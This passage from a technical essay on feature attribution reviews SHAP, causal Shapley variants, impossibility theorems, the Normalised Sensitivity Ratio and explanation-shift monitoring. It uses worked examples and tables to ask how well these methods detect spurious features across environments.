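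Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, have a more vivid version. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. The reading is

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U$$

where C is the carbohydrate intake, with mean 60 and standard deviation 25, Y is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes and 0 for the rest, and U is noise with standard deviation 10. Breakfast has no bearing on who has diabetes. But take a glucose reading of 130. By Bayes' rule, the probability of diabetes is 99% if C was 20, 21% if it was 60 and under 0.1% if it was 100, because a large breakfast explains the high reading. The Shapley values for C are accordingly negative at high intake, and a careless reader could conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

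C and Y both influence G, so G is a collider. Conditioning on a collider makes its independent causes dependent. Martin and Haufe regard suppression and this collider bias as the same thing.

One response is to require that a feature not statistically associated with the target get no importance. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, credit Wilming and colleagues (2022) with formulating this requirement. Martin and Haufe trace the underlying problem to Haufe and colleagues (2014), who observed that even the weights of a linear model highlight suppressors, and they cite Wilming and colleagues (2023) as showing that many popular methods do the same. The requirement matters because people use attributions to find flawed features or generate scientific hypotheses, and a suppressor is neither a flaw nor a discovery about the target.

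However, the model does use x₂, so a reliance score of 0 would be false. Clark and colleagues themselves write that optimal models must use suppressors to remove noise from informative features. Deleting x₂ because of its zero correlation would raise the error from 0 to 1/2. I think the disagreement is mostly about the word "importance". The criterion suits claims about the label but not claims about the model, so calling SHAP's 0.80 for x₂ an error assumes that "importance" refers to a feature's relation to the label.

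In the two-environment comparison, a suppressor's score can also change like that of a spurious feature. Suppose that in environment B the two features no longer share their noise, so x₁ = y + n′ with fresh noise n′, while x₂ is still n. The model trained in A now has an error of 2, worse than the error of 1 from always predicting the mean. Shuffling x₂ doesn't change this error, so its permutation importance falls from 2 in A to 0 in B. The importance of the spurious feature s in the worked example also fell to 0 in the decorrelated B. The two cases differ in the feature's correlation with the label, which is 0 in both environments for x₂ but 0.8 in A for s. An experimenter who planted the feature already knows which case applies, but with data from real sites, a loss-based score needs to be paired with an association score to tell them apart.

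### Causal versions of the Shapley value

Scoring each feature alone would satisfy the association criterion, but it misses features that are informative only in combination. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and take the values −1 and +1 equally often, and the label is their product, neither feature alone predicts anything and together they determine the label. (Martin and Haufe print this example with the values 0 and 1, for which it fails: the label's average is then 1/2 when x₁ = 1 and 0 when x₁ = 0.)

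Martin and Haufe therefore keep the Shapley formula and change what it averages. When feature $X_j$ joins a set S of other features, their cc-Shapley value counts

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j,\mathrm{do}(S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \mathrm{do}(S)]$$

where do(S) means setting the features in S by hand, which cuts them off from their usual causes. Setting the glucose reading by hand breaks its link with breakfast and diabetes alike, so breakfast no longer reveals anything about diabetes and its value is 0. The price is that someone has to supply the causal diagram, and the theory assumes that no hidden variable confounds the features and the label.

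*Causal Shapley Values* also uses interventions, but on the real features, and it measures the effect on the model's output. Take the model f = x₁ again, with both features at mean 0 and variance 1, and a linear relation between them with correlation r. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ shifts x₁ and so the output, and the attribution to x₂ is rx₂/2. If x₁ causes x₂, or a third variable causes both, the attribution to x₂ is 0. In all three cases, conditional replacement would give rx₂/2 and independent replacement would give 0.

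### What one case's attribution can prove

Even when the method of replacement is fixed, an attribution compresses a whole function into one number per feature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what this compression loses for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions for a case x add up to f(x) minus the model's average output over a reference distribution. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the same attribution as it would if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradient along a path from a reference input to the case.

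For a model f(c, s) = c + h(s), with s spread evenly between −1 and 1, the two properties force the attribution of s to be h(s) minus the average of h. At s = 0, this attribution is 0 both when h(s) = 0, so that the model ignores s, and when h(s) = 100s, so that a small change in s changes the output a lot. The attribution at s = 0 therefore can't be used to tell the two models apart. The general proof constructs such pairs for any input by keeping the model's behaviour near that input and changing the function far away until the average gives the desired attribution.

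The theorem treats the auditor's question as a statistical test. The auditor sees only the attributions and decides between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near x. Specificity is the worst-case probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case probability of rejecting it when the second is true. For every complete and linear method and every decision rule,

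$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss that ignores the model achieves equality, so no rule can guarantee more than guessing does.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply this to spurious features in Definition 3.8. Under the first hypothesis, the output doesn't change when feature j moves within δ of its current value, and under the second it changes by at least ε. (The printed formula bounds the output itself, but their explanation makes clear that they mean the change.) Corollary 3.9 states that the inequality holds for this pair of hypotheses. The definition covers only the model's sensitivity and doesn't mention the label or a second environment, so the corollary concerns detecting reliance on a feature, not an unstable link.

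The theorem needs three things:

- The feature takes a continuous range of values around the case, or at least many distinct values.
- The reference distribution puts some weight outside that neighbourhood.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain the bent functions.

Neural networks usually qualify, but the worked example doesn't because its features are binary and its model is linear. In that example, SHAP matched reliance exactly.

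The result also doesn't carry over directly to global averages. It fixes a single case, and Bilodeau and colleagues contrast this setting with "global" methods. Averaging the absolute attributions over all cases already separates the two models above, with a score of 0 for h(s) = 0 and 50 for h(s) = 100s. For two features, a short argument shows that a global SHAP score of 0 can be informative. Let a(c) be the model's average output over s, b(s) its average over c, and k its overall average. If the SHAP value of s with independent replacement is 0 for every combination of c and s, then

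$$\tfrac12\,[b(s)-k]+\tfrac12\,[f(c,s)-a(c)]=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad f(c,s)=a(c)-b(s)+k$$

Averaging the second equation over c shows that b(s) equals a constant minus b(s), so b is constant and f depends on c alone. The argument requires every combination of c and s to appear in the data, which may not happen if the features are strongly correlated.

A global score still can't show where a model is sensitive. With s spread evenly between −1 and 1, a function with slope 1 everywhere has a mean absolute attribution of 0.5. So does a function that is flat between −0.2 and 0.2 and has slope 1.5625 on either side. Small changes in s around 0 affect the first function's output but not the second's. This is a modest limitation for the two-environment test, which checks only whether a feature matters over a dataset.

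Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, again on individual cases. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether attributions identified the features to which the output was most sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images.

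Their remedy is to query the model directly. For ten features and a model whose output can't change faster than its input, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect a 1% response to a 5% change with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. A planted binary feature s takes far less compute to check, because running the model on each case with s = −1 and again with s = +1 directly measures how much the model relies on s. Any run of the test could include this measurement as a reference for the attribution scores.

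### Rankings that depend on the training run

A retrained-model test has the further problem that two models can fit the same data equally well and rank its features differently, as the exact copy of s in the worked example illustrated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) turns this into a theorem about rankings. A ranking is faithful if it follows the attributions of the model at hand, stable if it is the same for every model the training procedure could produce, and complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair. "Complete" has a different meaning in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.

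To prove this, suppose that one model gives feature j a higher score than feature k, and another gives k a higher score than j. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, say j above k. A stable ranking keeps that order for the second model, but a faithful one would have to reverse it.

The existence of two such models is the theorem's assumption, and Caraker and colleagues argue that collinearity (strong correlation between features) supplies it. But their argument also requires the features to play symmetrical roles. In A, c and s have a correlation of 0.4, and with enough data every accurate logistic model will still give s twice the weight of c. Their measurements show that correlation alone isn't sufficient either. On a breast cancer dataset they trained 50 gradient-boosted tree models and compared the order of each pair of features:

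| Pair of features | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean radius and mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |
| Mean area and mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |

The flip rate is how often two training runs rank a pair of features in opposite orders, and 50% is the rate expected by chance. A set of real loan records with correlations of up to 0.86 had no unstable pairs, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

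Their wider survey covered 77 public datasets, with 20 models for each. In 52 of them (68%), at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 was ranked in its less common order in more than 10% of the runs. A dataset counts even if it has only one such pair, so the figure doesn't mean that 68% of rankings are unreliable. In the main breast cancer experiment, the choice of test data also contributed to the instability. Fixing both the training and test data reduced the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102 out of 435.

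The exact rates deserve some caution because they vary between experiments. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, Caraker and colleagues report a flip rate of 48% in one experiment and 19% in another with fewer features and cases. Their results are also inconsistent about how much two features' effects must differ before their order stops flipping. At the same correlation, an effect difference of 0.2 gives a flip rate of 48% in one table and 0% in another.

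Switching to conditional SHAP doesn't help if the two features have equal effects and symmetrical positions in the causal diagram, because they can still exchange roles. Averaging the scores of many models makes flips less frequent, but it reports the features as nearly tied. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate from 19% to about 4%.

The two-environment test can falsely suggest that s has become less important. If s has an interchangeable partner and the experimenter trains one model in each environment, the order of the two features will differ between A and B half the time, even if the data haven't changed. Repeated training within A shows how much their ranking varies with the seed alone. A fixed-model test avoids this error because both sets of scores describe the same model.

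### Two causal diagrams, one dataset

Even with an exact score, a stable model and unlimited data, attribution from a single environment can't identify confounding. The two diagrams below both reproduce environment A of the worked example, and u is a hidden variable.

```
causal       s --> y --> c
confounded   s <-- u --> y --> c
```

In the causal diagram, s is balanced and y is set equal to s in 90% of cases. In the confounded diagram, u is balanced, and s and y are each independently set equal to u in about 94.7% of cases, so s equals y in 0.947² + 0.053² ≈ 90% of cases. In both diagrams, c equals y in 75% of cases and is independent of s given y. Every combination of c, s and y therefore has the same probability under the two diagrams.

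A score computed from these data, or from a model trained on them, must have the same distribution under both diagrams. But setting s to +1 by hand makes y = +1 in 90% of cases under the causal diagram and in 50% under the confounded one. The cc-Shapley formula doesn't distinguish the diagrams either, even when given the correct one. It uses interventions for the other features but only observed values for the one under study, so s gets a value of magnitude 0.8 under both. Intervening on s as well would correctly give 0.8 under the causal diagram and 0 under the confounded one, but computing these values requires an experiment or causal knowledge that the data from A don't contain.

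The problem can arise without hidden variables. For a chain of three variables, three causal diagrams imply the same conditional independences: s → y → c, s ← y → c and s ← y ← c. Caraker and colleagues discuss such diagrams but count only two for this case. In the first diagram, s causes the label y, and in the other two it is an effect of y.

What a second environment adds depends on what changed between the two. The table shows how often s and y agree in B.

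| Change in B | Causal diagram | Confounded diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Someone assigns s at random | 90% | 50% |
| Only the mix of c changes, through how c arises from y | 90% | 90% |
| y no longer responds to s or u | 50% | 50% |

Only the first row lets an experimenter tell the two diagrams apart. An experimenter who knows that only the assignment of s changed can rule out the causal diagram if the link between s and the label disappears, or the confounded diagram if the link survives. Invariant causal prediction uses the same logic, so it assumes that no intervention acts directly on the label.

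In the second row, the confounded feature predicts the label equally well in both environments. It is therefore a core feature under the definitions used here, and an attribution that gives it high importance in both environments is correct. Two hospitals with the same referral practice could share a confounder in this way, and comparing them would not reveal it.

In the third row, by contrast, the link disappears under both diagrams. The data from B are again identical, so even comparing the two environments can't show whether s was ever a cause. The atrial fibrillation feature in the operating-room records may be an example. A falling score in B is evidence that a relation is unstable, but treating it as evidence of confounding requires a separate reason to think that the label still arises in the same way.

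Environments that only weaken a correlation give weaker evidence than environments that remove it. Caraker and colleagues derive a lower bound on the number of cases needed to tell which of two correlated features has the larger effect, when an experimenter sets one and the other still follows it with correlation ρ. The bound is proportional to 1/(1−ρ)², so it is 100 times as large at ρ = 0.9 as at ρ = 0.

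## Using change across environments as the signal

One can measure how much a feature's score varies between environments instead of comparing ranks. A feature counts as core if its score stays steady and spurious if the score varies. In *From Training to Deployment*, Vlontzos and colleagues use this idea to define the Normalised Sensitivity Ratio, which they propose for auditing already-trained models.

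### The Normalised Sensitivity Ratio

The calculation needs a trained model f, data from several environments, and one environment to serve as the reference. For each feature j it goes as follows:

1. Take a case from an environment e and replace its value of feature j with a value drawn at random from the reference environment, leaving the other features alone.
2. Record the absolute change in the model's output, and average it over many cases and draws.
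3. Repeat this for every environment except the reference, then divide the variance of the averages by the square of their mean.

In symbols, with x from environment e and x′ⱼ from the reference,

$$\mathrm{CSR}_j(e)=\mathbb{E}\,\big|f(x_{-j},x'_j)-f(x)\big|,\qquad \mathrm{NSR}_j=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_e[\mathrm{CSR}_j(e)]}{\big(\mathbb{E}_e[\mathrm{CSR}_j(e)]\big)^2}$$

The second expression is the squared coefficient of variation. Neither expression contains the label.

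Vlontzos and colleagues study the ratio in a linear model of the data. The core features $X_C$ have the same normal distribution in every environment. Each spurious feature is a weighted sum of core features plus noise and an offset $\beta_e$, which could be a calibration error at one site:

$$X_S=\Gamma X_C+\beta_e+\xi,\qquad Y=w_C^{\top}X_C+\varepsilon$$

Their Theorem 4.1 covers any linear predictor that gives the feature a non-zero weight. The ratio is 0 for core features. It is positive for spurious features if the distances $|\beta_e-\beta_{\text{ref}}|$ between the environments and the reference aren't all equal.

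The proof is short. In a linear predictor with weight $\hat w_j$, replacing $x_j$ changes the output by $\hat w_j(x'_j-x_j)$, so

$$\mathrm{CSR}_j(e)=|\hat w_j|\,\delta_j(e),\qquad \delta_j(e)=\mathbb{E}\,\big|X_j^{\text{ref}}-X_j^{(e)}\big|$$

The squared weight cancels from the numerator and denominator of the ratio, leaving only the variation of δⱼ, the typical gap between a value from e and a value from the reference. This gap is the same in every environment for a core feature, but for a spurious feature it grows with the distance between the offsets.

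Suppose a measurement has a standard deviation of 1 at each of three sites, and its readings average 1 unit above the reference at one site and 3 units above it at another. The gaps are then 1.40 and 3.02, and the ratio is (0.81/2.21)² = 0.13, whether the model's weight is 10 or 0.01. If the readings instead averaged 1 unit above the reference at one site and 1 unit below it at the other, both gaps would be 1.40 and the ratio would be 0.

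Vlontzos and colleagues present the cancellation as an advantage, since the ratio detects a spurious feature even if the model gives it little weight. But an auditor usually wants to know that weight. In their linear model, the spurious features add nothing once the core features are known, so with enough data a least-squares regression gives them a weight of 0. On a finite sample, they get small nonzero weights by chance, and the ratio cancels the size of those weights, so the features score as high as they would with large ones. Near-perfect detection in a least-squares model is therefore evidence that the ratio finds features whose distribution changes between environments, but not that the model relied on them.

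The comparison between model types supports the same conclusion. Across least squares, ridge regression, random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, the ratio separated core from spurious features almost perfectly. The rankings from different model types had Kendall correlations of 0.53 to 0.61. With four features in each group, two rankings that agreed on the groups but were random within them would have an average correlation of 16/28 ≈ 0.57. So the models seem to agree on which features belong to each group but on little else, as one would expect if the signal comes from the data.

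### Where detection breaks down

Vlontzos and colleagues measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen spurious feature gets a higher ratio than a randomly chosen core feature. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. In the table, the environment with offset 0 listed first is the reference.

| Offsets | Distances from the reference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | only one | 0.500 |
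| 0, 1, −1 | equal | 0.318 to 0.584 |
| 0, 1, −1, 1, −1 | equal | 0.500 |
| 0, 1, −0.4 | unequal | 1.000 |
| 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | unequal | 1.000 |

With two environments, setting the reference aside leaves only one average, and the variance of a single number is 0. Equal distances have the same effect. The value of 0.318, well below chance, comes from shifts five times as large as the noise. At that size, the sampling error in a spurious feature's ratio is smaller than in a core feature's, which reverses the order. With five or more environments at unequal distances, and shifts at least as large as the noise within an environment, AUROC was 1.000 for all 30 random seeds.

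Small shifts are harder to deal with because the ratio shrinks with the fourth power of the shift. Halving a small shift makes the ratio 16 times smaller, so it soon becomes too small to distinguish from the sampling errors of the core features.

A feature that mixes core and spurious information is also hard to detect. If α is the core share, the ratio falls in proportion to (1−α)⁴ as α approaches 1. Vlontzos and colleagues infer that an even mixture has 1/16 of the ratio of a purely spurious feature. In their simulations, the fitted exponent was 2.58 for α up to 0.70, which suggests a smaller drop, to about 1/6.

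### Why a flipped correlation is invisible

The flip test is a bad match for this ratio. It usually has two environments, so the ratio is 0 for every feature.

Adding environments doesn't help if the flip leaves each feature's own distribution unchanged. In the worked example, s is +1 in half of all cases in every environment, so a random replacement changes it half the time. The average change in the log-odds is 2.20 for s and 1.10 for c, whether s agrees with the label in 90%, 50% or 10% of cases. These are also the mean absolute SHAP values. More intermediate environments would give the same two values, and both ratios would be 0.

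Using a non-linear model makes no difference in this example. When a replacement changes s, the output changes by |f(c,+1) − f(c,−1)|, which depends only on c, and the distribution of c is also constant. For features with more than two values, a non-linear model's ratio can change when the correlation between features changes, but no model's ratio can change in response to a shift that affects only the label.

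In the linear model behind Theorem 4.1, the spurious features differ between environments only in their means. Their covariance with the label is the same in every environment, whereas a flip test reverses the sign of that covariance and keeps the means fixed.

This matters for the example Vlontzos and colleagues use to motivate their method. A model predicts hospital readmission with 88% accuracy at one hospital and 62% at a partner hospital. It has learned to use the day of the week, because weekend triage at the first hospital concentrates severe cases. Each day of the week presumably accounts for about the same share of admissions at both hospitals. If so, a linear model's ratio for this feature would be close to 0 no matter how many hospitals were compared, and with only these two it is exactly 0.

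The ratio can also flag a core feature. If c were +1 in 90% of cases in the reference environment and in 50% and 10% of cases in two others, its ratio would be 0.06, even if c predicted the label equally well in all three. Vlontzos and colleagues acknowledge this limit and advise users to check that the means of the supposed core features are stable. But to do that, users already need some idea of which features are core, which the ratio was meant to tell them.

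### Using SHAP or permutation importance instead

Vlontzos and colleagues also allow other scores in place of the average output change. The user computes SHAP or permutation importance in each environment and takes the squared coefficient of variation of those scores. This needs no reference environment, so even two environments can give a ratio above 0. The table applies this calculation to the worked example's scores in A, the decorrelated B and the flipped B.

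| Model | Score | Ratio for s | Ratio for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Mean absolute SHAP | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed | Permutation importance, log loss | undefined | 0.25 |
| Retrained | Mean absolute SHAP | 0.50 | 0 |
| Retrained | Permutation importance, accuracy | 0.50 | 2.00 |

Like the original ratio, SHAP with a fixed model does not detect the flip. Permutation importance does, because it uses the labels, but its values for s are 0.71, 0 and −0.71. Their mean is 0, and the ratio divides by the mean. On real data the mean would be slightly off 0, so the ratio would be enormous and its size would depend on chance. The variance alone works better here, at 0.34 for s and 0.02 for c.

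When the model is retrained in each environment, permutation importance wrongly identifies the core feature as the spurious one. The core feature's importance is 0.25 in the decorrelated B and 0 in the other two environments, where the model's decisions follow s alone. Relative to its mean, this importance varies more than that of s, so the core feature gets the higher ratio. SHAP with retraining correctly identifies s as spurious, but only because the decorrelated environment is included. With just A and the flipped B, the SHAP ratio for s would be 0, because a retrained model relies on s equally in both.

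### What the invariance methods detect

Invariant causal prediction and invariant risk minimisation also look for differences between environments. Proposition 1 of *From Training to Deployment* compares the ratio with a simplified version of each, applied to one feature at a time. The version of invariant causal prediction regresses the label on the feature in each environment and checks whether the intercept varies. The version of invariant risk minimisation computes the gradient of the squared error at a coefficient of 1 and checks whether that varies. For core features, none of the three gives a signal. For spurious features in the linear model, with the core features centred at 0, the conditions for detection are:

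| Method | Detects a spurious feature if |
|---|---|
| Normalised Sensitivity Ratio | the distances from the reference are unequal |
| Invariant risk minimisation, simplified | β² varies between environments |
| Invariant causal prediction, simplified | β varies between environments |

Two sets of offsets separate the first two methods. Both sets use the third environment as the reference. For offsets (1, −1, 0), both distances are 1, so the ratio should fail, while β² takes the values 1, 1 and 0. The measured AUROC was 0.47 for the ratio and 1.00 for the simplified invariant risk minimisation. For offsets (−1, 1, 1), the distances are 2 and 0, but β² is always 1. The ratio had an AUROC of 1.00, and the simplified invariant risk minimisation had 0.87 instead of the predicted 0.5. Vlontzos and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to sampling noise that differs between core and spurious features.

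Both failures depend on arbitrary choices. With the first environment as the reference, the offsets (1, −1, 0) lie at distances 2 and 1, and the ratio detects the feature. If someone measured the other feature from a zero point that made its offsets (0, 2, 2), β² would vary and simplified invariant risk minimisation would detect it. Simplified invariant causal prediction should have detected the feature in all four sets of offsets that Vlontzos and colleagues tried, but its AUROC was only 0.68 to 0.86, because a variance estimated from three to five intercepts is unreliable.

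When the link between s and the label flips in B in the worked example, the gradient for s is 0.4 in A and 3.6 in B, while the gradient for c is 1 in both. The simplified invariant risk minimisation therefore finds the flip with two environments. The simplified invariant causal prediction misses it because the intercept is 0 for both features in both environments. The full method of Peters and colleagues tests whole regressions, including slopes, and would reject every subset that contains s. It would accept c alone, but also the empty subset, because the label is balanced in both environments. Those two subsets have no feature in common, so the method would return nothing, neither naming s as a cause nor confirming c.

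*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* proves a stronger result for the ideal form of invariant risk minimisation. In a family of two-bit environments that differ only in how often the unstable bit agrees with the label, any two different environments are enough to identify every invariant predictor. The only invariant predictors are one that always returns 0 and one that uses the stable bit alone.

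The practical form also has solutions that use the unstable bit. It relied on that bit more than ordinary training did in the earlier example, where the stable bit agrees with the label 90% of the time. Its loss after a flip was 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for a predictor using only the stable bit. Extra environments helped only if the unstable bit's average rate of disagreement with the label was roughly between 29% and 71%. Training on A and the flipped B together would give an average of 50%, so a flipped environment is especially useful for this method.

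### Results on bike rentals and wine

For the tests on real data, Vlontzos and colleagues used two public datasets and relied on domain knowledge to decide which features were causal. The bike-sharing data have 17,379 records and 12 features. They counted eight features as causal, such as temperature, humidity and hour of the day, and the other four (season, month, weekday and year) as spurious. The wine data have 6,497 records and 11 features, six of which they counted as causal. Precision@7 is the share of causal features among the seven that a method ranks as most likely to be causal.

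| Method | Bikes: Precision@7 | Bikes: AUROC | Wine: Precision@7 | Wine: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, linear model | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Ratio, SHAP | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Ratio, permutation importance | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Average of the three rankings | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| LASSO coefficients | 0.58 | 0.51 | not reported | not reported |
| Random order (calculated) | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

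Eight of the 12 features in the bike data are causal, so a random order would average 0.67. The best versions of the ratio beat that by 0.08, or about half a causal feature more in the top seven. Vlontzos and colleagues stress that the ratio beats LASSO, a linear regression that pushes small coefficients to 0, by 17 percentage points, but LASSO does worse than a random order. On the wine data, most results are close to chance.

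In their headline result, Vlontzos and colleagues equate a Precision@7 of 0.75 with finding six of the eight causal features, but six hits in the top seven would give 0.86. A score of 0.75 corresponds to 5.25 hits. The table averages four types of shift, so one run with six hits and three with five would produce that score.

They also report that a significance test classified 10 of the 12 bike features correctly, with four false negatives and no false positives, but four errors would leave only eight correct. The test's null hypothesis is that a feature is causal, so a false negative should be a spurious feature that the test missed. There are only four spurious features, so on that reading the test flagged nothing, and it was right about eight features only because it treated all 12 as causal.

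The way the environments were built also complicates the bike results. Each environment is a group of months, so month and season, which both count as spurious, necessarily differ in distribution between environments. Temperature differs by 6.2 to 9.4 °C but counts as causal, so by the logic of Theorem 4.1 it should get a positive ratio. Weekday counts as spurious, although its distribution should barely differ between groups of months.

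The permutation version also fitted a separate random forest in each environment, so it didn't audit one existing model. The SHAP version's results depended on how closely the forests fitted the data. Its Precision@7 was 0.66 when the forests explained 95% of the variance within an environment, and reached 0.75 only after the researchers tuned the forests to explain about 75%.

### Detecting shift from explanations

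Companies that run a model often get new inputs long before the labels, so a related line of work uses changes in attributions as a warning sign. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) keep the model fixed and compute SHAP values for held-out training data and for the new data. They then train a second classifier to predict which dataset a case came from, using only its SHAP values. If this classifier performs at chance, with an area under the curve (AUC) of about 0.5, the model treats both datasets alike. If it does better, its coefficients indicate which features account for the difference.

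This method compares the full distribution of SHAP values, so it can detect changes that an average hides. In one simulation, the label was the product of two normal features plus noise, and the correlation between the features rose from 0 to 0.2. Standard tests on 50,000 cases detected no change in either feature alone (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but the SHAP values of both features changed, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. In such a model, each feature's SHAP value is about half the product of the two features, so its distribution depends on their correlation.

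The additive model in the worked example is a harder case. The SHAP value of s depends only on s, and that of c only on c, so the distribution of each SHAP value stays the same in a flip. Their joint distribution changes, because c and s agree in 70% of cases in A and in 30% in the flipped B. Mougan and colleagues restrict their second classifier to linear models, and a linear classifier would stay at an AUC of 0.5. Adding the product of the two SHAP values as an input would raise the AUC to 0.70.

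Even this signal exists only because c predicts the label and so can roughly stand in for it. If c were pure noise, s and c would be uncorrelated in every environment, and no method without labels could detect the flip. Mougan and colleagues state that their method can't detect a change in how the label depends on the inputs. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), which evaluates the approach more widely, reports the same limit. It also finds that, for the same change in inputs, different features drive the shift in different prediction tasks, so the detector reflects something about the model.

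Mougan and colleagues also trained a model on 2014 census data from California to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. They compared its SHAP values on that data with those on 2018 data from California, other states and Puerto Rico. The values differed least for California and most for Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference. This comparison shows where the model's behaviour changed, but without labels it can't show whether the predictions got worse.

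Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, object that SHAP rankings can stay the same while a model fails. They trained random forests and boosted trees on several datasets, including criminal-justice and credit records, then added noise to the test inputs and compared the top features by mean absolute SHAP. They report that feature importance stayed stable even where accuracy fell and false positives rose sharply for protected groups, and they call this stability misleading.

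A score of reliance, though, should stay stable when the model is fixed, as in the worked example. Some types of noise also preserve the ranking. For example, if a linear model's features are each normal with variance 1, adding independent noise of variance 1 to every feature multiplies every mean absolute SHAP value by √2, so the order doesn't change. Zafar and colleagues are still right that a stable SHAP ranking doesn't show that a model is working, and they recommend combining it with other monitors.

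In *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) ran the most careful test of whether attributions change before a model fails and so could serve as an alarm. They registered their predictions in advance. Their models classify graphs, which are networks of nodes and edges, and a separate explainer scores each edge. A conformal predictor outputs a set of labels designed to contain the true one 90% of the time, and failure means it no longer meets that target.

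They first had to correct the drift measure. When an edge disappears, its total importance falls even if the model would use it as much as before if it were present. A SHAP average can similarly fall because a feature's distribution has changed. They divided each edge's importance by how often the edge was present. They also grouped edges by their structural role, because renumbering the nodes alone had moved the uncorrected measure by 0.69 in synthetic graphs.

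Their main measure tracks how much importance is lost by the edges that the model used at the start. In the synthetic graphs, the model could recognise most positive cases from either of two substructures. If one erodes, the model can use the other, so its attributions should change before its predictions fail. The table gives the median number of steps by which the alarm preceded failure, over 30 seeds for each type of change.

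| Change in the graphs | Prediction | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
| One substructure thins out | early alarm | 9 |
| Its nodes disappear | early alarm | 13 |
| Its nodes disappear and irrelevant ones appear | early alarm | 8 |
| Its edges move to new nodes | early alarm | −14 |
| Both substructures collapse at once | no lead | −1 |
| Harmless new nodes appear | no alarm | no alarm |
| Background edges become denser | failure without alarm | no alarm |

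The failed prediction concerned edges that moved to new nodes. A measure of how importance is distributed over roles gave an early warning there, but Szandala and Raczkowski added that measure after seeing the result. In the last row, the conformal guarantee failed in all 30 runs and the main measure gave no warning in any of them, as they had predicted.

The early alarm depended on what each model had learned. Of the 30 models, 18 could still classify accurately after the researchers deleted the first substructure. When that substructure's nodes disappeared, the median lead for these 18 models was 29 steps. The other 12 had a median of −3.5 steps across the gradual changes. Attributions therefore drift only if the model has something else to rely on. The fixed model in the worked example cannot shift its reliance, because its weights are the same for every case.

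Szandala and Raczkowski also compared their attribution measure with simpler ones that use only the graphs, not the model. When each measure's alarm threshold was set so that harmless changes raised no alarms, comparing the nodes' edge counts gave a median lead of 8 steps, against 3 for the attribution measure. It also detected the denser background edges. At the default threshold, however, it raised an alarm in 87% of the harmless runs, while the attribution measure raised none.

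On real transaction networks, the attribution measure raised an alarm in all 15 runs with artificial drift, a median of 27 steps before failure, and in none of the 15 runs without drift. When a real market shut down abruptly, neither this measure nor any other label-free measure tested gave advance warning.

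## Experiments that plant a spurious feature in image models

The best-known cases of an attribution exposing a spurious feature come from image classifiers. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues applied their method, LIME, to a network for telling wolves from huskies. LIME hides patches of an image, fits a linear regression to the network's responses and uses the coefficients as scores. The scores showed that the network recognised wolves by the snow behind them. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to a classifier of horses and cars. LRP passes a network's output back through its layers and divides it among the pixels. It highlighted a photographer's watermark in the images.

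In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) point out that such demonstrations conflict with studies in which practitioners struggled to find spurious signals using explanations. An attribution map that highlights a watermark is weak evidence that the model relies on the watermark, unless the map looks different for a model that ignores it. To make that comparison, an experimenter has to control whether the feature predicts the label.

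Nearly all of these experiments score the pixels of one image at a time, so they don't produce a global attribution. Averaging the scores pixel by pixel across images would rarely help, since the same pixel can show an ear in one image and sky in another. But the experimenter knows which pixels a planted feature occupies, and can compute a global score for that feature by adding up the scores of those pixels in each image and averaging the totals over a dataset. Averaging smooths out the noise in individual images, but it can also hide a difference between images that contain the feature and images that don't.

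### Making sure the model uses the planted feature

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put every bird in a bird-and-dog dataset in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. A convolutional network trained on these pictures was 97% accurate at classifying backgrounds with no animal in them. Adebayo and colleagues inferred that a correct attribution map should highlight the background and not the animal.

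They compared the maps of 15 attribution methods with a mask of this kind, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, both variants of a gradient method called SmoothGrad, scored 0.06 and 0.08. With a second mask, all 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and one of the SmoothGrad variants scored highest. But the second mask was weighted by the method's own attribution for the bare background, so a high score partly shows that the method's own attributions are consistent with each other.

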